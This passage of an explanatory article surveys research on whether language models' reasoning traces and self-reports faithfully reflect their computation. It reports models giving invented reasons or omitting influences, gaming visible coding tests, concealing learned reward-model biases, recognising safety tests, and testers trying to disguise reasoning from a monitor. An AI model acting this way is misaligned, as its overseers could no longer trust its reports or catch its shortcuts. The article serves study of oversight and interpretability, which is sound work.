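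The smallest rates are hard to interpret. Claude's 0.04% is only two pairs, and Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous. Better filtering had already lowered the range across models from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the paper to 0.04–13.5%. More reasoning didn't help Claude. When allowed to reason for longer, it answered many questions it had previously declined for lack of information, and it sometimes made up grounds for the answer.

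In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed the facts it cited but not its argument, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. These might just be recall errors, because rewording a question can change which facts the model retrieves. That doesn't explain the roughly 18% of pairs in which only the argument changed. (Both figures are medians across eight models.) Activations recorded before the reasoning began also partly predicted the bias. Arcuschin and colleagues still call the evidence preliminary because they compared outputs and didn't trace the computation.

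They found a different problem in competition maths. One task was to find the positive integers *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and gave the correct answer, *n* = 1. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step invalid. The trace contains no such examination, though we can't tell from this how the model arrived at the right answer.

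*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a newer method that changes details of a prompt and checks whether the model's explanation predicted the effect. The method needs no planted hint, and it also found many varied cases of unfaithful traces in a reasoning model.

### Omissions, invented reasons and unnamed influences

A hint test gives the same mark to several different failures. If the maker's name influenced the pump assistant, its trace could go wrong in at least three ways:

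- **Omission.** The trace accurately compares the flow rates and doesn't mention the maker. Each line is true, but the account is incomplete.
- **Invented reason.** The trace claims that pump A fails above 10 metres, although the report contains no such figure, or it credits page 4 with a decision that page 4 didn't affect.
- **Unnamed influence.** The maker's name makes the assistant look harder for pump B's strengths. It writes those down, and they then really do lead it to choose pump B.

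*Would this change your answer?* separates traces that give a wrong cause from traces that omit an important part of the decision. Nothing in the second kind is false, but a reader still can't use it to predict what the model will do. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead separates reasons that a model constructs to defend an answer it has already settled on from steps that look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

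The failures need different remedies. A reader can catch an invented figure by opening the report, but can't look up something the reasoning leaves out. Even a test that alters the steps would be misleading if the reasoning omits an influence, because the steps would pass despite the omission.

### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that reasoning traces should not be treated as a way to make a model interpretable. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces treated them this way. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that much of the case against traces relies on hint tests. They argued that these tests penalise traces for being incomplete, although any short account of a network's computation must be incomplete.

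They first repeated the standard test on three small models and found at least 80% of traces unfaithful in every setting. They then ran two other tests on those same traces. One replaced the trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It did for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful traces in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. The other test trained the model to forget a single step and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer.

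Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and measured how often at least one of *k* mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the rate rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces, though a user normally sees only one. They infer that the model left the hint out of its other traces for lack of room. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one in 16 would do so 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, of the time. Zaman and Srivastava answer that random variation should have produced similar growth for the other hints, whose curves stayed nearly flat in the small models. But those curves would also stay nearly flat if the chance of a mention was close to zero. The long unfaithful traces that Yanda Chen and colleagues found are also evidence against a lack of room.

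Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. Let *p*(*question*, *trace*) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. They combine questions and traces from the two runs:

direct effect = *p*(hinted, original) − *p*(original, original)

indirect effect = *p*(original, hinted) − *p*(original, original)

The indirect effect is the change in how often the model gives the hinted answer when the question stays unhinted but the trace is replaced with one the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with the original trace and 35% of the time with the replacement, the indirect effect is 0.25. With the professor hint, this effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even when the trace didn't mention the professor.

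So these traces helped produce the decision. But they didn't mention one of the influences on it, and calling them faithful would be generous. If a maker's name biases the assistant's comparison and that comparison then produces the choice, the technician sees what looks like neutral engineering and is misled about the reason for the choice.

The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to decide which traces mentioned the hint was also unreliable. It agreed with people 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If those figures come from the same set of labels, about 16% of the traces contained a mention, and a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with people 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions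 held.

### Faithfulness as a flow of information

Hint tests cover only the influences that somebody thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted a measure that works on any task. They write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer. In a faithful trace, whatever in the prompt affects the answer should pass through the trace (*P* → *C* → *A*), with no shortcut from *P* to *A*. They require three properties:

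- **Sufficiency:** *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so a reader who has only the trace can tell what the answer will be.
- **Completeness:** *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero. *I* is mutual information. Once the reader has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing *C* changes *A*.

Completeness fails if the assistant's trace compares flow rates but the maker's name then directly changes which pump it picks, and necessity fails if the assistant would pick pump B whatever it wrote.

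The first two properties are not logically independent, although Jia and colleagues say they are. Once the trace is known, the prompt can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than remains, so *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) can't exceed *H*(*A* | *C*). If every trace ends with "buy pump B" and the answer always follows that line, both quantities are zero even if the maker's name shaped every earlier step, so a trace can satisfy these definitions without naming something that influenced it.

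They estimate sufficiency by having an outside language model read the trace. For the other two properties, they measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's representation, then calculate the prompt's and the trace's shares of the total sensitivity. A high share for the prompt suggests a shortcut.

To validate this, they compared two models on cases where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, against 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen as more faithful, as expected. Another measure of necessity, which hides the trace from the model and records how far the answer shifts, ranked the models in the opposite order. These results are weak support, because a measure with no validity would rank two models correctly half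 the time. They also used hint-mentioning as the standard for faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava had just criticised.

The measures did point to a way to change the training. When a small model was given a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time, it learned through ordinary reinforcement learning to follow the guess but seldom wrote it in its trace. Jia and colleagues changed the training so that only positions in the trace directly affected the weight updates. The model then wrote the guess in its trace much more often, and it also did better when the guess was wrong. In a second task, models had to repair faulty code but were rewarded for passing a few visible tests, and they learned to type in the expected outputs. With the changed training they still cheated, but their traces usually showed it.

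### What an unfaithful trace can still give away

METR argues that what a trace needs to include depends on what people want it for. A company worried about sabotage needs enough in the trace to notice the sabotage, but not a full account of every influence on an answer. METR also argues that the usual hints are too easy for models to be a good test of this, because a model can take in "the answer is C" without writing anything down.

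METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to maths problems that the model had failed all ten times it tried. One clue gave the answer as (123 × 456 + 789) − 49,956. The models usually had to calculate this in the trace, getting 56,088, then 56,877, then 6,921.

METR scored the traces in two ways. A trace is strictly faithful if it acknowledges the clue, and faithful in a relaxed sense if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step of working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw 8 × 2 in a dream, gets 16, adds 7, and answers 23. This trace is faithful only in the relaxed sense, because it gives a false source for the calculation but shows the steps.

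Models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on hard clues. METR found only three plausible failures by the relaxed standard in 21,272 traces in which the model couldn't have used the clue without writing. A separate model, which saw the problem and the trace but not the clue, recognised 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Professional testers spent 119 hours on prompts meant to disguise the reasoning, including one that made the model talk like a caveman, but the disguises mostly made the traces look stranger.

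In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. Their unfaithful use of hints was concentrated in simple hints.

METR's detection rate probably overstates how reliably clue use can be detected. The prompts pushed the models to use the clues, the clues were often near-copies of one another, and the honest traces came from different prompts. False alarms can also outnumber correct ones when clue use is rare. If one answer in 100 used a clue, 10,000 answers would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones.

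The argument is convincing for complicated plans but much weaker for the pump assistant. Favouring a familiar maker takes no calculation, so the assistant doesn't need to write it down. METR makes the same point about simple behaviour, giving the example of a model that considers an applicant's race or sex when reviewing a résumé.

### People leave out influences too

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in a shop. The experimenters laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

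As far as anyone can tell, the shoppers weren't lying when they gave reasons that sounded right for choosing stockings. So a missing influence in a trace is poor evidence of deceit, and people leave out influences too. It would also be unfair to demand that a trace list every cause of an answer, since no human explanation does.

The comparison is loose, because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a trace comes before the answer and can help produce it. The explanation an assistant writes for its user afterwards is a closer match. The comparison also doesn't make either kind of account safer to rely on. People know that stated reasons can be incomplete, which is why examiners mark papers without names on them and officials have to declare their investments. Arcuschin and colleagues add that if a system generates thousands of candidate answers and keeps the most convincing,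 it may select the one with the most misleading reasoning.

In one respect, the assistant is easier to check than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who would have remembered their first visit if sent back to the table. The technician can remove the makers' names from the test report and ask the assistant again as many times as she likes, in a new conversation each time.

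## Can the computation itself be described, by researchers or by the model?

If the pump assistant changes its choice when the technician removes the makers' names, she learns that the names mattered, but not how. Researchers who can record the model's activations can try to trace how the names affected the answer. They can also ask the model how it chose, but they need to check its reply, ideally against those activations.

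### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model used to compute one token of its output. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), explains how they build one.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. The MLPs consist of artificial neurons, and a typical neuron does several unrelated jobs, so labelling the neurons one by one doesn't explain much. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda tackled this problem with transcoders, which are extra networks that imitate MLPs using more readable parts. The Anthropic method extends the idea:

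1. Train a transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from *features*. Few features are active at any one time, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record where the transcoder's output differs from the real one. These differences enter the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer.
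4. Remove the features and links that have little effect on the answer.
5. Sort the remaining features into groups by hand. Three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts might form one group.
6. Suppress or swap groups in the original model, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Training the transcoder means minimising

Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + sparsity penalty

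where *y* is the real output of an MLP, *ŷ* is the transcoder's imitation, and the sum runs over the layers. The penalty grows as more features become active. A heavier penalty makes the features easier to read, usually at some cost in accuracy.

One feature's contribution to another is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the earlier feature's activation and *w* is the strength of the connection between them. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 1. These contributions can simply be added together only because the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed at the values they recorded.

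The last step matters because a transcoder can produce the right output in a different way from the model it imitates. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model itself, not just the transcoder, uses the intermediate step.

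### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The same model correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Its graph has two main paths, which run in parallel:

- A rough path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and gets "about 92".
- A last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and gets "ends in 5".

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of medium precision.)

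To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6". The last-digit path collapsed and the rough path stayed mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But when they suppressed "ends in 9" instead, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same logic would predict. The two paths are evidently separate, but the graph doesn't predict exact answers.

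Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer 95 again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

The reply is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 with the 9. But in the school method, the tens depend on what the ones carry over, whereas the model's rough path kept working when the researchers disrupted the ones. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, it learned to add through whatever weight changes produced right answers, and neither process made the explanation match the method.

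The last-digit features were also active in unexpected contexts. The "6 plus 9" feature, for example, was active in academic citations, where the model seemed to be adding a journal's volume number to its founding year to predict the date. When the researchers swapped the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model's explanation of its arithmetic doesn't indicate that it uses the same features to predict dates in citations.

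### Coverage, labour and error

Addition is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those.

The transcoder is also only an approximation. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model, the error was 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the smaller model's MLPs with the transcoder, without correcting its errors, the resulting model had the same most likely next token as the original about half the time. They used a fairly hard set of prompts, which excluded tokens that the original model had got wrong or predicted with great confidence.

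The method can't explain how the model answers some questions. In one example, Claude had to choose when the Second World War ended from the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph attributed Claude's choice of B to features that respond to the text after "(B)" when that option is correct. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that part of the computation ran through the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The method would probably have the same problem with the pump assistant, since choosing a pump from a table depends on which entries the model attends to.

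In another case, a user asked for malicious software in scrambled capital letters and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The method also takes a lot of skilled work. People have to label and group the features, because none of the automatic grouping methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough. The researchers made labeling mistakes even on addition. From example texts alone, they mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, and they corrected the label only because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers. Nobody can test every relevant case for a feature that seems to represent, say, distrust of a supplier.

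Later work has made the method easier to use and check. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* calculates the graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users intervene on the features, but users still have to interpret the graphs themselves.

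### Words that a model is ready to say

A newer technique doesn't need a transcoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activations that it could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

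*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation in layer *l* at position *t*. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. These are the words that the activation tends to make the model output in general, which may not be the words it is about to output.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers gave "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component and left the rest alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

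The researchers ran the same kind of swap on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The expected new answer ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test used a single swap, such as France for China, across different questions about capitals, languages and continents, with similar sets for months, animals and numbers. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. So the words on the list often have the role in the computation that they seem to have, but a reader can't assume this in a given case.

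One test separated what a model can report from what it only uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and had it name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have relied on something the swap hadn't changed.

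In a second experiment, the model continued text whose lines were all the same width. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no line lengths appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered correctly, and this time the number appeared in the lens while it was reading the text. Changing that number changed the model's answer, but making the same change during the continuation task didn't move the line breaks.

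This is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn how a model works by asking it. The question led the model to compute a number in a form it could report, and the number was correct. But the model had not used the number in that form when deciding where to break its lines.

The lens picks out a small part of the activations, which typically contains about 25 words at a time and never explains more than 10% of the variation. When the researchers suppressed this part, the models still classified and extracted text well but did badly on questions with unstated steps. Suppression harmed performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its working, as expected under the stored-state view of reasoning traces.

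The lens mostly shows the results a model computes rather than how it computes them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. It didn't show how the model added 4 and 17, which may involve parallel paths like those for 36 + 59.

The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that many parts of the brain can access. Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models share several functions of such a workspace. They don't claim that models share its full architecture, and they take no position on how this relates to subjective experience. They also describe the lens as incomplete, partly because it covers only concepts that fit in one token. When swapping number words failed, they couldn't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens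 represents them badly.

The main experiments used Claude models, but an article on Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example with an open model, so others can at least apply the technique.

### Asking a model about its own activations

The addition case shows that a model can describe its own processing incorrectly. To test whether it can ever do so correctly, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. The simplest way is to put something into the model's activations and ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments of this kind, which Anthropic first published in 2025.

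The tester records the model's activations for a concept such as "betrayal" and subtracts the average for other concepts, which leaves a pattern specific to betrayal. The tester then tells the model that somebody may have injected a thought into it, adds the pattern to its activations, and asks whether it notices anything. In one example reported by VentureBeat, Claude replied that it was experiencing "something that feels like an intrusive thought about 'betrayal'".

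Such replies were uncommon. Even at the layer and injection strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, succeeded only about 20% of the time, according to Knowledge Atlas' notes on the paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

False alarms seem to be much rarer than misses. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant, so they attribute the ability mainly to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

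If those results hold up, testers can give some weight to a model's report of an injection, but very little to its failure to report one.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection result in large open models but interpreted it differently. The models could often detect that something was wrong without identifying what it was. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple, and they needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. On this interpretation, the models do detect the injection but may invent their description of it.

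Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of the test with their lens. When they injected no thought but made the model begin its reply by claiming to have noticed one, its most likely next word was "elephant". That word was already among the top words in the lens while the model was reading the question. The answer would have been false as a report of an injection, but it did reflect something in the activations.

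When they injected the lens pattern for another word, such as "lightning", the model reported that word in most trials. The lens selects patterns because they make a model likely to say a particular word, which may explain why this result looks better than Lederman and Mahowald's. The model said "lightning" only in the part of its reply where it was describing the thought, which is more telling than how often it reported the word.

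### Telling a true self-report from a lucky or learned one

Suppose a tester injects 50 concepts into a model, one at a time. The model detects 10 of them and names each one "apple". If one of those 10 was an apple, that reply will look impressive but be correct only by luck. The tester therefore needs to score detection and naming separately, and account for how often the model gives each name regardless of which concept was injected.

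A model can also name the injected concept correctly without detecting the injection. Injecting "betrayal" makes a model more likely to write about betrayal. If it writes a sentence about a disloyal friend and then reports thinking about betrayal, it may only have inferred the concept from that sentence, as any reader could. The tester should count a report only if it comes before the concept has appeared in the text. An injection might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question, so the tester should include unrelated questions to which the answer is no.

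These checks all test whether the report depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The explanation of 36 + 59 probably fails this test, because a model that really did carry the one would have given the same explanation.

Training makes the problem harder in one respect, because it can teach a model the right phrases. Researchers trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to report briefly injected concepts, and it then correctly identified a volcano, a concept that wasn't used in the training. Testing on new concepts is the right precaution, because a model that had only memorised which phrase goes with which pattern would fail.

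It is harder to check whether a model has correctly explained why it chose pump B than whether it has correctly named an injected volcano. The researchers knew the right answer for the volcano because they had put it there, but nobody has a known correct account of the model's ordinary processing to compare its explanation with. A developer could train a model to reproduce explanations based on attribution graphs, but the model would also learn the graphs' omissions and labelling mistakes.

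Training a model's reports can also change the reasoning they describe. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations. Words such as "honest" now appeared in the lens during those conversations, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This could be a useful way to improve behaviour, but training a model to give better accounts of its reasoning may also change how it reasons, so earlier findings about it may no longer apply.

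### The complete account is too large to read

In one sense, the recorded activations of an open model are already a complete account of its computation, but nobody can read them.

Features help, but not enough. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a test report of 1,000 tokens would activate features about 235,000 times. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of features tenfold and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, they published the effect of cutting more or less severely:

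| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features still in the graph. A person could study a 27-node graph in an afternoon, but it leaves out about two-fifths of what drives the answer. Researchers then group the nodes by hand and summarize the groups in a sentence such as "the model adds in two parallel paths". An influence like the maker's name could be lost at any of these stages.

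A readable description of the computation may itself be unfaithful, so it needs its own test, which interventions can provide. If one feature drives another as described, suppressing the first in the original model should weaken the second. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence in the graph and the real effect. This is encouraging, but the corrected transcoder and the original model responded in broadly similar ways only one layer after an intervention, and their differences compounded over further layers.

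Making a graph easier to read can also make it less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues use one transcoder that spans all the layers, which shortened the average path from input to answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3. In one example, it collapsed a chain of seven features about Copenhagen that a layer-by-layer transcoder had kept. If the model works through those seven steps, the shorter graph misrepresents the computation. In a toy network whose true circuit was known, this kind of transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced a sequence of dependent steps with a sum of separate single steps. The penalty that keeps the features readable partly caused this.

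The graphs can still be useful. For example, the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the last digit separately has held up in direct tests. But a graph isn't reliable just because it is derived from the network's internals.

### Causes that nobody logged

The best reason to study the computation, despite the labour and error involved, is that even a good record of the evidence can't reveal an influence that nobody logged, such as the maker's name. The technician wouldn't think to test for that influence unless she already suspected it.

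Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned a hidden habit of this kind in training. It catered to known biases in the program that scored its answers, which, for example, gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training had also penalised the model for mentioning these biases, so asking it would not reveal them. Inside the model, they found a feature that represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, whatever the subject, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text was presented outside a dialogue. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%.

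The researchers knew what the model was hiding, and finding a bias that nobody has thought of would be harder. The Jacobian lens may be more useful for that, because it lists words without researchers having to decide first what to look for. During some safety tests, it listed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes behaved in harmful ways that it hadn't before.

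The opposing argument is that a mechanism explains how a model reached an answer but doesn't show that the answer is right. Arithmetic makes 95 the right answer to 36 + 59, regardless of the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the model had answered 85, researchers could have drawn an equally detailed graph of how it got there.

One of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples shows why both arguments are right. They described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and asked the model which one other symptom to ask about. It answered chest pain, which they consider an excellent choice for telling heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. But the model's features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the man's symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two conditions. A doctor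 can use her medical knowledge to judge that the question suits this patient, but that tells her little about which question the model will produce next time.

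## What is gained and lost when reasoning is made easy to read?

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Doctors could question it about its reasoning and get an accurate reply, because it already reasoned in readable rules. A typical rule was that if an organism is rod-shaped, Gram-negative and grows without oxygen, there is some evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion, searching for rules that could establish it and prompting the doctor for the facts those rules needed.

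If the doctor typed WHY instead of answering MYCIN's question, it displayed the rule it was trying to apply. If she typed WHY again, it displayed the rule that needed the first rule's result. Typing HOW listed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful because MYCIN replayed the rules it had used.

They weren't always helpful, though. William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN's rules into a teaching program, pointed to a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. MYCIN could display the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug can stain developing teeth. The program didn't need the reason to apply the rule, so nobody had included it.

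Michael Wick and William Thompson argued in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992) that a trace of a program's steps suits the engineers who maintain it better than the people who use it. Users may need an explanation that reorganises the steps and adds knowledge the program never used. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem and deliberately let the line of explanation differ from the program's line of reasoning.

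A pump assistant built like MYCIN would print every rule it had tried, including the dead ends. One built on Wick and Thompson's plan might write that pump B keeps its flow at 12 metres and explain why flow falls with height. The technician would probably prefer the explanation, but an engineer investigating why the assistant keeps choosing the wrong pump would need the full list of rules.

Language models have no such rules to replay. A complete record of their activations is too large to read, and the reasoning trace shows only part of the computation. Developers can still decide how training shapes the trace and who can see it.

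### Rewarding readable traces

To stop R1 from mixing languages in its traces, DeepSeek used a language-consistency reward:

reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

DeepSeek rewarded its model for the fraction of words in a reasoning trace that were in the question's language. A 200-word trace with 180 English words would score 0.9 for an English question. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but kept it because people preferred the more readable traces. The reward depends only on the language of the words, so an irrelevant paragraph in English scores as high as one that settles the answer.

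In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a stricter standard in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, which was whether a weaker reader could check the text. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In its helpful role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its other role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. However, the prover was less accurate than it could be when trained for correctness alone. The experiment predates reasoning models, and it made the solutions themselves easier to check, not a reasoning trace written before them.

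In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe REMUL, a method designed to avoid the loss of accuracy. A "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. Software cuts the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three "listener" models continue from each cut without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker's reward is the number of these nine continuations that end in the speaker's answer. If the speaker chose pump B and six continuations also end with pump B, the reward is 6, whether or not pump B is the right choice.

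A separate stage trains the model for correctness, using only the words of the final answer. The table shows averages over four sets of reasoning problems for one model, Qwen3-14B. The middle column shows the share of cases in which the model cited a hint that had changed its answer. A language model rated legibility.

| Training | Accuracy | Hint cited | Legibility (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
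| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| REMUL (separate stages) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |

Adding the two rewards left the model less accurate than before training and less likely to cite the hint. Training in separate stages kept much of both gains. After REMUL, the model needed more of its trace to reach the right answer, and mistakes the researchers inserted into the trace affected its answers more.

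The improvements are small, and some could be luck. One problem set has only 120 questions, so its gain of 2 percentage points amounts to two or three questions. The gain of 3.1 points on a set of 3,259 logic puzzles is more convincing because it amounts to about 100 puzzles.

Sivakumaran and colleagues also tried rewarding the model directly for citing hints. It then cited them 78% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 46%, and inserted mistakes affected its answers less than in any other version. The reward had improved the model's result on one test of faithfulness and worsened it on another, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores for a trace's legibility and its coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains), but advises developers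 not to train on them, for the same reason.

### Is a clearer trace a more faithful one?

Sivakumaran and colleagues hypothesized that reasoning others can follow will be more faithful, and the listener reward improved both faithfulness and legibility. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that readers are poor at picking out the steps that actually mattered.

Both results can be right, because REMUL's measures apply to whole traces, while Du and colleagues compared steps within a trace. Suppose training makes every line of the pump assistant's trace clearer and gives the trace more influence on the assistant's choice. The choice may still depend on a single line that converts feet to metres, and that line may look no more important than the other nineteen.

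The two studies do differ on whether a reader can take clarity as a sign of faithfulness. The table gives only weak support for doing so. When Sivakumaran and colleagues added the rewards together, legibility stayed the same while the rate of citing hints fell by about 2 points. A developer may be able to improve both properties with the right reward, but a technician reading one clear trace doesn't know what reward shaped it.

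### Whether a weaker model can continue the trace

Legibility ratings are opinions, usually a language model's. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead tested how well small models could finish a problem when given the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning trace. They repeated the test with longer and longer parts, and the score is the small models' average accuracy over all the lengths. If a small model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 100% at the end, the score is 55%.

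Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems (81%) but ranked 11th on how well small models could continue its traces. The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and usefulness to weaker models, and report a correlation of −0.39 between the two.

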